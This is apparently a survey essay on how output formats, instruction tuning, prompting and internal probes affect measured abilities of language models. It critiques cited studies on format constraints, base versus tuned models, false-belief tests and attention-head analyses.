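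The contrast between strong and weak models is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan later reran Sonnet with the long schema, it scored 60% and 63%, compared with 93% in the original set of runs. Fan suspects a change in the company's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. Until the drop is explained, Sonnet's results are weak evidence that strong models can handle long schemas without losing accuracy.

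The two papers appear to contradict each other on Haiku 4.5. In *The Format Tax*, it was one of three recent closed-weight models that lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format, and its MATH-500 score rose by about 1 point. Lee and colleagues used two fields, a limit of 8,192 tokens, and problems of mixed difficulty, while Fan used 25 fields, a limit of 2,048 tokens, and only the hardest problems. Fan also tested a two-field schema on those problems, and it didn't hurt Haiku, so the long schema and the short limit explain most of the disagreement.

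### The case that format makes no difference

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They argue that earlier studies tested few kinds of task and often changed the rest of the prompt along with the format. They also report that Will Kurt ran new experiments on the datasets from *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that structured output improved the results, and blamed the decline reported in that paper on prompts that weren't comparable.

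Yuan and colleagues therefore asked for the same two things, reasoning and an answer, in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. They repeated each test with five personas, such as a teacher and a detective, and checked whether the format changed which questions the model got right. This comparison is cleaner than most, but the 48 scenarios behind the headline figure all concern GPT-4o. They consist of 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance.

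One of the eight tasks, about running computer networks, was also too small to reveal much. It had only 40 questions, and the difference between GPT-4o's scores of 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON counted as no effect.

Fan replies that output formats lower accuracy when a task stretches the model, and that the small effects on GSM8K agree with Yuan and colleagues' findings. In their study, GPT-4o got about 95% of the GSM8K problems right. But it scored only 69% when checking facts in 1,782 statements about bank customers, and JSON didn't lower that score. The simple schema may be a better explanation, because a two-field schema didn't lower GPT-4o's accuracy on Fan's hard mathematics problems either.

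The results for small models are in an appendix, and they look different. On GSM8K, asking for JSON lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 84.1% to 60.3%. Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 9B and gpt-oss-20b lost between 0.4 and 3 points, and none of those losses was significant. These figures exclude questions where the model didn't produce valid JSON. Counting those questions as wrong lowers Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 87.9% to 71.1%, but the lower score mixes poor reasoning with failure to follow the format instruction.

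Yuan and colleagues conclude that small models are more sensitive to format. But six of the seven significant format effects they found among these models came from Llama 3.1 8B, so the conclusion rests largely on one model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also found a loss of about 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, but traced it to enforcing the format, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' study, requesting the format was enough to cause the loss. The wording of the request probably matters a lot for this model.

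### When a constraint helps

A constraint can also prevent mistakes. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) explains that a constraint guarantees failure if it rules out every correct answer, and success if it leaves only correct reasoning and the correct answer. Real formats fall between these extremes. GPT-5.4 nano scored 7 to 14 points higher on ZebraLogic when Lee and colleagues asked for a format, apparently because the template made it work through the clues more carefully. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often hurt instruction-tuned models on tasks that required them to write.

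Limiting the length of answers, another kind of output constraint, helped large models but not small ones in one experiment. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* reports results on 115 problems that small models had solved more often than large ones. Three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and four with 32 to 405 billion answered the problems again under a word limit (50 words for mathematics). The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell 3.1 points from 84.4%. On the mathematics and science problems, the large models overtook the small ones.

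The study's choice of problems exaggerates this result. Large models had done unusually badly on them and small models unusually well, so almost any change of prompt could be expected to narrow the gap. The reversals also come from just 13 mathematics and 11 science problems. On the reading questions, the word limit left the small models' lead almost unchanged, at about 24 points.

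## Does instruction tuning take ability away from small models or bring it out?

Instruction tuning changes a model's parameters, while changing the prompt or answer format does not. A model's score can therefore change after tuning because the model lost or gained an ability, or only because tuning changed which formats bring out its abilities.

### Early studies disagreed

Google researchers led by Jason Wei described FLAN, one of the first instruction-tuned models, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They trained a base model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 existing datasets, reworded as instructions such as "Translate 'how are you' into Chinese." They grouped the datasets by type of task and kept one group out of the training to test the model on a type of task it hadn't been trained on.

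FLAN did much better than its base model when neither had examples in the prompt. Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* reports that it improved on 21 of 25 tasks. The same training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar kinds of task. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks had filled the smaller models' capacity.

On that explanation, small models lost abilities that the largest one kept. But a drop in scores on prompts without examples could also mean that tuning only masked those abilities. Testing the tuned 8-billion-parameter model again with a few worked examples would help distinguish the two.

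In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar drop in smaller models that they had trained with human feedback, and called it an alignment tax. The T0 and Flan-T5 projects found instead that small models gained from instruction tuning. Both started from versions of T5, an older Google model that first learned by filling in gaps in text, so their models differed from FLAN in more than size.

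*An Exploration of Methods for Zero-shot Transfer in Small Language Models* tried to separate the effects of different kinds of training on models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Training on many general tasks at once improved performance by 31% on average, and adding tasks from the same domain as the test improved it by another 37.6%. Instruction tuning improved it by only 2%. If models this small have room for many tasks, a few dozen seem unlikely to fill a model of 8 billion parameters. The large gains also look more like new learning than hidden ability coming out, because instruction tuning contributed so little. This could again be checked by giving the models worked examples in the prompt before any of this training. If they did nearly as well, they must have had much of the ability already.

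### Tuning models with 100 million parameters

If limited capacity explains FLAN's result, tuning should hurt the smallest models most. In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) tuned models with 100 and 140 million parameters that had learned from about 91 million words, roughly as much language as a ten-year-old has encountered. They used two datasets, one of telephone conversation transcripts and one of questions and answers that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had written from Simple Wikipedia articles. They made five tuned versions by mixing the datasets, using one after the other in either order, and using each alone.

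They then tested the models in two ways. In the first, they trained every model further on a particular language task, with up to 10,000 examples, and measured how well it did that task. On every task, at least one tuned version beat the model without instruction tuning, but the differences were small and no version was best throughout. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because with five tuned versions and no real differences between the models, a tuned version would come first by chance five times out of six. The versions tuned on one dataset after the other give slightly better evidence, since only they scored above the average of all the models on every task.

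The other tests used the probabilities the models assigned, without any further training. They covered grammar, everyday knowledge, keeping track of where objects are, and how well a model's predictions match people's reading times. Capone and colleagues found no clear trend for or against tuning on these tests. The tests contain no instructions, so tuning couldn't raise the scores just by making the models better at following instructions. But a serious loss of grammar or knowledge should have shown up in the scores.

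Capone and colleagues suggest that tuning may have made the models better at conversation and question answering to the detriment of their general language ability. They point out that the tuned models had processed about a quarter more text and still didn't consistently do better. But much of the extra text was repeated, since the conversations and Wikipedia articles were already in the earlier training data. It would help to compare the tuned models with another copy of the model, trained on the same number of additional words of ordinary text. If that copy did better on grammar, tuning would have prevented an improvement rather than removed an ability the models already had.

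### Twenty attempts at a mathematics problem

Tuning has its largest reported benefit for a small model in mathematics. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their tuned versions, from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. They measured pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 20 attempts gives the right answer. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then

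pass@20 = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰

A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem per attempt would solve 88% of them under pass@20. Pass@20 is therefore a poor measure of what a user who asks once will get, but it can detect an ability that a single attempt would usually miss.

The formula assumes that the attempts differ, and here the base models had a big advantage. For each base model, Munjal and colleagues took 20 different first tokens and let the model continue from each one, so every attempt started differently. For the tuned models, they drew 20 replies at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature, T, controls how random a model's choices are:

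P_T(token) is proportional to P(token)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.05, the exponent is 20. If a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, it picks the second about once in 3,300 times. The 20 replies from a tuned model were therefore often nearly identical, and pass@20 gave it little more chance of success than a single attempt.

The tuned models also had to reply in JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The base models could write freely, and a separate small model picked out their answers. These are the results for seven of the eight pairs, with the base model's score before the arrow and the tuned model's after it:

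| Model | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, eight examples | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% → 84.8% | 83.3% → 85.8% | 75.0% → 78.0% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 86.5% → 72.0% | 93.3% → 90.1% | 72.0% → 86.2% |
| Llama 3B | 56.7% → 61.9% | 73.9% → 81.3% | 29.0% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% → 67.9% | 93.0% → 96.1% | 85.8% → 73.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% → 67.0% | 96.2% → 97.4% | 88.8% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% → 58.2% | 95.4% → 91.5% | 52.6% → 59.8% |
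| Kimi K2 (about 1 trillion) | 98.9% → 67.6% | 97.9% → 95.8% | 93.8% → 94.2% |

Llama 3B more than doubled its score on MATH-500 after tuning. The choice of grader doesn't explain the rise, since the score also rose under another automatic grader, from 33.6% to 64.2%. The test design doesn't explain it either, because it favoured the base model. Tuning either taught the model some mathematics or brought out an ability that the base model hadn't shown in 20 varied attempts. Testing the base model with worked examples and several hundred attempts would help to decide between these. If it then solved about two thirds of the problems, most of the ability was there before tuning, but new learning would be the better explanation if it stayed near 30%.

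Size alone doesn't predict this kind of gain. Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, gained only 3 points, because its base version already solved 75% of the problems.

The largest drops are in the larger models. On GSM8K without examples, the tuned versions of the four largest models in the table scored 58% to 68%, around 30 points below their base versions. With eight examples in the prompt, the tuned models scored 92% to 97%, so tuning had masked their ability rather than removed it. This masking doesn't support the argument about small models, because tuned Llama 3B did better than its base version and tuned Qwen3 0.6B was less than 2 points behind.

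Munjal and colleagues infer that tuned models depend on examples to reason well, but a problem with the prompt, the JSON or the scoring probably affected all the tuned models in the same way. Kimi K2 scored 67.6% on the school problems in GSM8K but 94.2% on the much harder competition problems in MATH-500. A model with about a trillion parameters also did no better on GSM8K than one with 8 billion. Letting the tuned models answer in free text, and extracting their answers with the same small model, would test this explanation.

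Qwen3 8B's apparent loss on MATH-500 after instruction tuning depends on how the automatic grader parses mathematical notation. One grader scored the tuned model 12.4 points below its base version, while another scored both at 83.0%.

Munjal and colleagues reported larger losses in small models on MedCalc, a collection of medical calculations, but the base models' scores look unreliable. Without examples, the tuned version of Llama 3B scored 33 points below its base version, and tuned SmolLM3 3B scored 23 points below its own. These two base models are unrelated, yet they have the same score, to the hundredth of a point, in six of the seven question categories. The base version of Qwen3 8B without examples also has the same seven scores as the base version of Qwen3 0.6B with one example. Some rows seem to have been copied by mistake, so the MedCalc results can't support a claim of loss until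 someone repeats the test.

Munjal and colleagues also tested altered versions of MATH-500 problems, designed so that a memorised method no longer works. The tuned Qwen3 14B's score fell from 84% to 68%. They give these scores only for tuned models, and the base models might have fallen just as far, so it isn't clear that tuning made the models more dependent on familiar problems.

### How much can a prompt do without tuning?

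If a base model already has an ability, a good prompt might bring it out as well as tuning does. Work on larger models gives this idea some support. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that tuning mainly changes the style and format of a model's replies and adds little to what the model can do.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tested how far prompting gets with small models. They took two model families, each in a small and a medium size, and compared three conditions. The base model received only the question, or it received a general instruction and three examples of well-written replies before the question. In the third condition, the tuned model received the question. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement. The share of the benefit that prompting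 can provide is

share = (prompted base score − plain base score) / (tuned score − plain base score)

The scores are averages over the five ratings, and the last column applies the formula to them:

| Model | Base, question only | Base, with instruction and examples | Tuned | Share from prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 34% |
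| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 80% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 96% |

A short prompt gives EuroLLM most of the improvement that instruction tuning does, so most of that improvement came from ability the model already had but didn't show. For Llama, the prompt gives about a third of the improvement at both sizes. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that the families differ because Llama's developers also trained it on people's preferences between replies, while EuroLLM's didn't.

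Small models still benefit more from tuning in absolute terms. Averaged over the two families, small models scored 1.78 lower than medium ones when the base models were given only the question, 1.23 lower when they were also given the instruction and examples, and 0.72 lower after tuning. This fits the view that a bare question is especially hard for a small base model.

If tuning improves a model's scores more than prompting does, the extra gain isn't necessarily new ability. Three examples in a prompt may be too few, or the wrong ones, and a judge gives higher scores to long, well-organised replies. For factual accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.20 with only the question, 2.79 with the longer prompt and 3.92 after tuning. Tuning is unlikely to have taught it that many facts. The judge may have marked the untuned model's replies as inaccurate because they wandered off the question. Testing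 the same facts by probability scoring before and after tuning would show whether the model had learned them.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen also rated how safely the models responded to harmful requests. After tuning, EuroLLM 1.7B's score fell from 2.88 to 1.63, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose from 2.39 to 4.53. Tuning probably made EuroLLM 1.7B better at complying with requests, including harmful ones, rather than taking away an ability to refuse. A base model that answers a harmful request with irrelevant text does no harm, but only because it can't give a useful answer. In both families, the small base model scored higher on safety than the medium one when given only the question.

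A test of general knowledge found no sign of a broad loss in somewhat larger models. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) asked models what share of people in various groups have diabetes, own a home or have used certain drugs, and compared their answers with US survey data. In five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the tuned version did at least as well as the base version overall, although tuning made DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 3 27B worse on some questions. All the scores were low, and the scale stops at zero, the score for uninformed guessing, so the test would miss further losses in a model that was already worse than guessing.

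### Tracking a belief without an instruction to follow

False-belief tests are a good example because researchers have given the same stories to base and tuned models in several formats. In a typical story, David leaves some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The model then continues the sentence "David thinks the wine is in the" or a sentence about David going to get the wine. It passes if it gives a higher probability to "garage" than to "fridge". In other versions David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is "fridge". People get about 83% of such questions right.

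The model only continues a text, so it has no instruction to follow or answer to format. Tuning should leave these scores unchanged if it only taught models to cope with instructions, and lower them if it damaged their grasp of other people's beliefs.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared 17 models on 192 versions of 12 stories. Overall, instruction tuning raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.33 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57), which would take a model from 50% correct to about 58%. The test format contained no instructions, so this modest improvement suggests that tuning taught the models something new or changed how they tend to respond.

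A model that always names the place where the wine really is gets half of the stories right by habit. A better measure of whether the model takes account of what David saw is how much more often it chooses the original place when he was away:

difference = accuracy when he was away + accuracy when he watched − 100%

A model that ignores what David saw gets a difference of 0, whatever its habit, and one that always answers correctly gets 100. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give the accuracies for OLMo 2 at the end of its main training, before any tuning. The differences follow from them:

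| Parameters | "Goes": away | "Goes": watched | Difference | "Thinks": away | "Thinks": watched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 77% | 2 | 29% | 75% | 4 |
| 7 billion | 4% | 100% | 4 | 56% | 69% | 25 |
| 13 billion | 54% | 90% | 44 | 94% | 19% | 13 |
| 32 billion | 83% | 75% | 58 | 98% | 35% | 33 |

The 7-billion-parameter model almost always names the true location after "goes", so its perfect score on the stories in which David saw the move doesn't show whether it understands beliefs. After "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model usually chooses the original location even when David saw the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this from ordinary usage, because people often say that someone "thinks" something when it may not be true.

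Kouwenhoven and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through three stages of tuning. The model learned first from example replies, then from pairs of replies in which one was better, and finally from rewards for answers that a program could check. The first two stages somewhat improved the smaller models' scores on stories in which the character was away. The 32-billion-parameter model gained least on these stories because it had little room to improve. On stories in which the character watched, tuning mostly had little effect, but it lowered accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter model and, after "goes", for the 1-billion-parameter model.

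The 1-billion-parameter model's fall doesn't show that tuning took away an ability, because its base version hardly distinguished between the two kinds of story, with a difference of only 2 points. The base version scored 77% because it had a habit of naming the true location, and tuning weakened that habit. On this test, the model lacked the ability before tuning, though other formats might reveal some of it. The 32-billion-parameter model is more likely to have lost ability, because its base version did take account of what the character saw. An evaluator could check by giving the tuned version a few examples of both kinds of story. If that restored its accuracy, tuning had only strengthened a misleading habit.

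Further training to reason step by step had a more uneven effect than ordinary instruction tuning. It raised overall accuracy more but made models worse at stories in which the character was away and the question used "goes". An evaluator who reported only the overall score would see an improvement and miss that the models now depended more on the wording.

### Does the chat format bring out more?

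*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 base and instruction-tuned models on the same 192 passages. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and only 14 models responded reliably to what the character had seen. A model with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 points higher on average, while instruction tuning made no significant difference. OLMo 2 13B had the best score, 74.5%, and its base and tuned versions did equally well.

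This doesn't necessarily contradict the small benefit that Kouwenhoven and colleagues found. Trott and colleagues compared a single average for each model across families, so other differences could easily hide an improvement of a few points. Comparing each tuned model with its own base version would be a more sensitive test.

Tuned models might also be at a disadvantage when continuing bare text, since they were trained on conversations. Trott and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 21 tuned models, using the chat format each had learned. They replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, such as "Where does David think the wine is?", and began the model's reply with "David thinks the wine is in the". They then compared the probabilities of the two places as before.

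Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, a small but significant difference (p = 0.03). The best models didn't improve. The plain format had therefore hidden some ability, but less than 3 points of accuracy on average, and the models were still far below human accuracy. The new test changed both the format and the wording, so it can't show which change helped. It also supplied the beginning of the reply, so it didn't measure how often the models would have answered correctly in their own words.

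Neither study supports the claim that tuning takes false-belief reasoning away from small models. The smallest models mostly had little of this ability before tuning, and tuning improved most scores slightly or left them about the same.

### What Anna thinks Ben thinks

Tuning had a much bigger effect on a harder version of the test, about what one person believes another believes. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models short stories in which Ben thinks a cup is blue and Anna knows it is really red. The model had to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". Both colours appeared in every story, in random order, so a model that always repeated the last colour would score 50%.

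The base version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 9% and the tuned version 94%. Base models failed at every size up to 32 billion parameters, usually by giving the cup's true colour. Tuned models also failed below about 7 billion parameters. At first sight, tuning gives models the ability if they are large enough to learn it.

Steele and colleagues then tried to bring the ability out of the base models. Ordinary examples barely helped. The 7-billion-parameter model rose to 11%, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 37%, with answers that depended on the order of the colours. But when the prompt set out the reasoning in two steps, first Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, the models scored 99% and 100%. Because the models' parameters had not changed, Steele and colleagues conclude that the base models could already do the task and needed only a cue.

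This is the clearest case for masking among the comparisons of base and tuned models, but the scaffold may have made the task too easy. Once the text gives Ben's belief as a separate step, the model may only have to repeat it. The original test has a similar weakness. Its unfinished sentence ends with "Ben thinks the cup is", and the story contains the same words followed by the right colour. Even with the colours shuffled, a model could pass by copying the colour that follows the matching phrase, without working out what Anna believes about Ben.

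The two scores for Qwen2.5 7B also come from different formats. Steele and colleagues report that the tuned version scores close to chance on this task when it continues plain text, and does well only in a chat. The rise from 9% to 94% therefore combines the effects of tuning and of the chat format. In plain text, tuning seems to have moved the model from almost always giving the true colour to choosing about evenly between the two colours.

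In another version of the test, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another moves it, and the model has to say what the second thinks the first believes. The story never states this belief, which makes phrase-matching harder. Tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 97%, so it can do more than match phrases. Tuned Llama 3.1 8B had scored 88% on the cup stories, but here it scored only 57% to 65% and mostly chose by the order in which the story mentioned the places. An evaluator who used only the cup stories would have credited both models with the same ability.

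Even here, a model could pass by always choosing the place where the first character left the object. Adding stories in which that character stays and watches, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did for the simpler test, would rule this out. An evaluator could then give the base and tuned versions these stories in the same plain format, with and without the two-step scaffold, to find out what tuning contributed. If, with the scaffold, the base model did as well as the tuned one, the ability was masked. If the base model still failed while the tuned one passed, tuning had probably taught the model something.

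### When a small model fails after several examples

Steele and colleagues also tested whether the base model Qwen2.5 3B could track simpler beliefs. In one task, Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, and the model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Without examples, the model got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on who painted last. With four examples, it again got 87% right, and the order no longer affected its accuracy. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model had the ability and needed the examples to show it.

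The other task states both what Anna believes and what is true, then asks about one of them. Four examples raised the base 7-billion-parameter model to 95% or more. The 3-billion-parameter model became worse at reporting the belief because it picked up a strategy based on sentence order. Steele and colleagues take this to mean that the ability was absent at that size.

The first verdict is better supported because the model passed a fairer version of the test with its parameters unchanged. The second relies on one kind of elicitation, and Steele and colleagues' results show that failure with one kind is weak evidence that an ability is absent. Ordinary examples also failed to help the 7-billion-parameter model work out what Anna thinks Ben thinks, but a different prompt raised its score to nearly 100%. Before concluding that the 3-billion-parameter model lacks the ability, an evaluator should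 also try the two-step scaffold on it and test its tuned version.

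## What happens inside a model when an instruction fails?

A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal activity contains the information needed for the right one. Researchers look for that information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples how to combine the numbers in a model's activity into a prediction. Wong and colleagues used these probes to study answer letters.

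### A small model that always says yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 could tell if conclusions followed from lists of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the rest had one change of meaning that made them wrong. The model answered YES every time, so it scored 50%. A probe on the model's internal activity was right about 90% of the time, even on forms of argument it had not been trained on.

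The probe turned out to be mostly unnecessary, because the model's output scores for the two answers held nearly the same information. The margin between them is

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

The model answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero, and m was always above zero. But m tended to be higher for valid conclusions. In a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the higher margin 89% of the time and the higher probe score 96% of the time. When Villuri and colleagues replaced zero with a higher threshold, chosen using other forms of argument, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 82%, mainly by centring the margins on zero.

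A strong bias towards YES therefore masked the ability. An evaluator could have found it by reading the output scores, without looking inside the model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example of why a wrong answer doesn't mean that the model lost the information. Suppose the first answer always gets a score of 0, while the second gets −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses the first answer, but the second answer's score still shows which one is correct.

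The bias was much less of a problem in larger models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 94% when Villuri and colleagues limited it to YES or NO. Its score fell to 85% when it could write freely, below the 4-billion-parameter version's 93%, and 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither word.

### Information in the text and in the answer

In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used probes to find where in a prompt the instruction has its effect. They gave models five yes-or-no tasks, each with 5,000 short texts. The models judged whether a text was grammatical, contained a stereotype, was coherent, described a plausible situation, or ended with a correct conclusion about a story that tests understanding of other people's beliefs. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

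One prompt had the instruction before the text, another had it after the text, and a third had four worked examples and no instruction. At each layer, Waldis and colleagues trained one probe to predict the correct judgement from the activity at the text tokens, and another to predict it from the activity at the answer tokens.

| Measure | At the text | At the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest spread in probe accuracy across the three prompts, in points | ±0.7 | ±2.2 |
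| Correlation between probe accuracy and the model's accuracy | −0.15 | 0.62 |
| Change in probe accuracy after blocking the instruction from all later tokens, in points | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| Change in probe accuracy after replacing the instruction with an unrelated one, in points | −2.0 | −10.0 |

The correlation is Kendall's τ, which compares the order of results two at a time:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in the opposite order

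Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.62 means that in about 81% of pairs of results, the one with higher probe accuracy at the answer also had higher model accuracy. For probe accuracy at the text, the figure was about 43%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

These models process text from left to right, so an instruction that comes after the text can't affect their internal activity at the text's tokens. Since the probe did about equally well when the instruction came first, the models seem to extract much the same information from a text whether or not they have already processed the instruction. Waldis and colleagues conclude that instructions mainly affect how a model turns this information into an answer.

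The correlation at the answer may arise partly because the probe detects the word the model has just written, such as "yes". The probe's predictions matched the model's replies best in the early layers, where the activity is closest to the word, which fits this explanation. The same objection doesn't apply to the low correlation at the text.

### Blocking the instruction

To test cause and effect, Waldis and colleagues interfered with attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from earlier tokens into later ones. When they blocked attention from all later tokens to the instruction, accuracy fell by 58 points from about 66%, which implies a final accuracy of about 8%. Random yes-or-no answers would have scored 50%, so most of the replies can't have been "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues accept that the models may have lost information about the answer format, and treat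 the 58 points as an upper limit on the loss of task information. It would help to record separately whether each reply was of the right kind, as *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) does with a measure called instructional accuracy.

Blocking the instruction only from the text, so that it could still affect the answer, lowered accuracy by an average of 4 points. The effect varied widely between tasks, with accuracy falling by 13 points on grammar and rising by 6 on the belief stories. At least for grammar, it seems to matter that the model can use the instruction while it processes the text.

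In another experiment, closer to the argument about task demands, Waldis and colleagues reversed the labels, so that models had to answer "no" for an acceptable text and "yes" for an unacceptable one. The models' accuracy fell by up to 20.9 points, but probe accuracy hardly changed at either the text or the answer. The extra demand thus lowered the score without removing the information. However, the result also counts against using the probe at the answer to explain behaviour, because the probe's accuracy hardly moved even when behaviour changed a great deal.

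### What changes with size and tuning

Waldis and colleagues repeated the measurements on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, task information grew by 30% at the text and 46% at the answer. For OLMo, the increases were 20% and 30%.

At the text, probe accuracy was similar across the Qwen models in the early layers, then rose higher in the larger ones. At the answer, it stayed nearly flat across the layers in the 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameter models, but rose substantially in the 7 and 32 billion parameter models. This partly supports Hu and Frank's argument, since small models seem to have particular trouble turning extracted information into an answer. But they also have less information at the text, so better test formats can't be expected to close the whole gap with large models.

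Instruction tuning left the information at the text almost unchanged but clearly increased it at the answer, most of all on tasks that needed knowledge or reasoning. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern when predicting whether a model would answer correctly. Predictions from output probabilities were much better for tuned models than for base models (by 0.29 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but predictions from internal activity were only slightly better (by 0.08). Both results fit the view that tuning often brings out abilities that a base model already has. However, Waldis and colleagues compared base and tuned models only on prompts with an instruction, which base models handle badly. Worked examples in the prompts might have narrowed the difference.

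### Heads that name the task

Probes detect information but don't change it. The studies of answer letters also used activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used patching to study why a model succeeds with one prompt and fails with another that asks for the same thing.

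They focused on attention heads. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, has 1,024 of them. They interpreted a head's output by converting it into words, using the step that normally turns a model's final activity into scores for the next token. One head's output converted to "cities" and "towns" when the model had to name the capital of Japan, and to "companies" when it had to name the maker of a product.

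Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. They counted a head as one if, in at least 10% of the prompts of a given style, its ten highest-scoring words included at least one from a list of words describing the task. Across 17 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, translating words and naming capitals, an average of 73% of a task's heads were the same whether the prompt used an instruction or examples.

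Successful prompts activated more of these heads, and activated them more strongly, than failed prompts did. Adding examples to a prompt had a similar effect, and in 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of the active heads. To test whether weak activation caused the failures, Yang and colleagues took prompts that the model had got wrong and replaced the output of each lexical task head:

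new output = k × (the head's average output on successful prompts)

Raising k fixed some of the failed prompts. It also strengthened the correct answer in other heads, which retrieve facts about the subject, such as "Tokyo" for Japan.

In a related experiment, the prompt contained only the subject, such as "Japan:", and didn't indicate the task. Patching the heads recovered 10% to 90% of normal performance, depending on the task. Activity from instructions and from examples worked about equally well, but activity from a related task, such as naming currencies, did not have the same effect. Because the patched activity was averaged over many prompts, it was unlikely to carry the answer to a particular question.

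Some failures came from a competing task. One prompt paired "Siri" with "Apple" and the missile "Hwasong-6" with "North Korea", then asked about the "Bluesmobile". The model answered "America" instead of the car's maker, Dodge. Attention heads for naming a product's country were more active than with clear examples, and heads for naming its maker were less active. But North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country, so a country is a reasonable answer, and the failure reflects the ambiguous prompt more than the model's ability to follow it.

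Yang and colleagues also examined base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For most tasks, these had fewer lexical task heads than their tuned versions, but the heads were largely the same, and patching them had a comparable effect. Tuning therefore seems to build on a mechanism that base models already have.

### Why another study found different heads

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, had found that instructions and examples mostly rely on different heads. They ranked heads by their effect on the answer. First they gave the model an uninformative prompt, such as examples with shuffled answers or an irrelevant text in place of the instruction. Then they replaced one head's output with its average from prompts that did specify the task:

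head's effect = P(correct answer with the replacement) − P(correct answer without it)

They did this separately for instructions and examples, and kept the 20 heads with the largest effects for each. The two lists shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and only four in Llama 3.1 8B, for both the base and tuned versions. Two random lists of 20 from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average, so even four is far more than expected by chance.

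The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they selected heads differently. Yang and colleagues chose heads whose output described the task in words, using a fairly low threshold. Davidson and colleagues kept only the 20 most influential heads, so a head that ranked 15th for examples and 25th for instructions would not count as shared. When Yang and colleagues compared their lexical task heads with the top 20 heads from this kind of ranking, the two sets barely overlapped.

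A model can represent the same task in several places, and some of these representations depend on the form of the prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found further evidence of this in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. The attention heads that most affected performance represented the same concept very differently in open-ended and multiple-choice questions, while a largely separate set represented it more consistently.

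Davidson and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the 20 heads to form a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. When they added the vector built from instructions to a model's activity, accuracy on bare questions rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The gains were smaller in Llama 3.2 1B.

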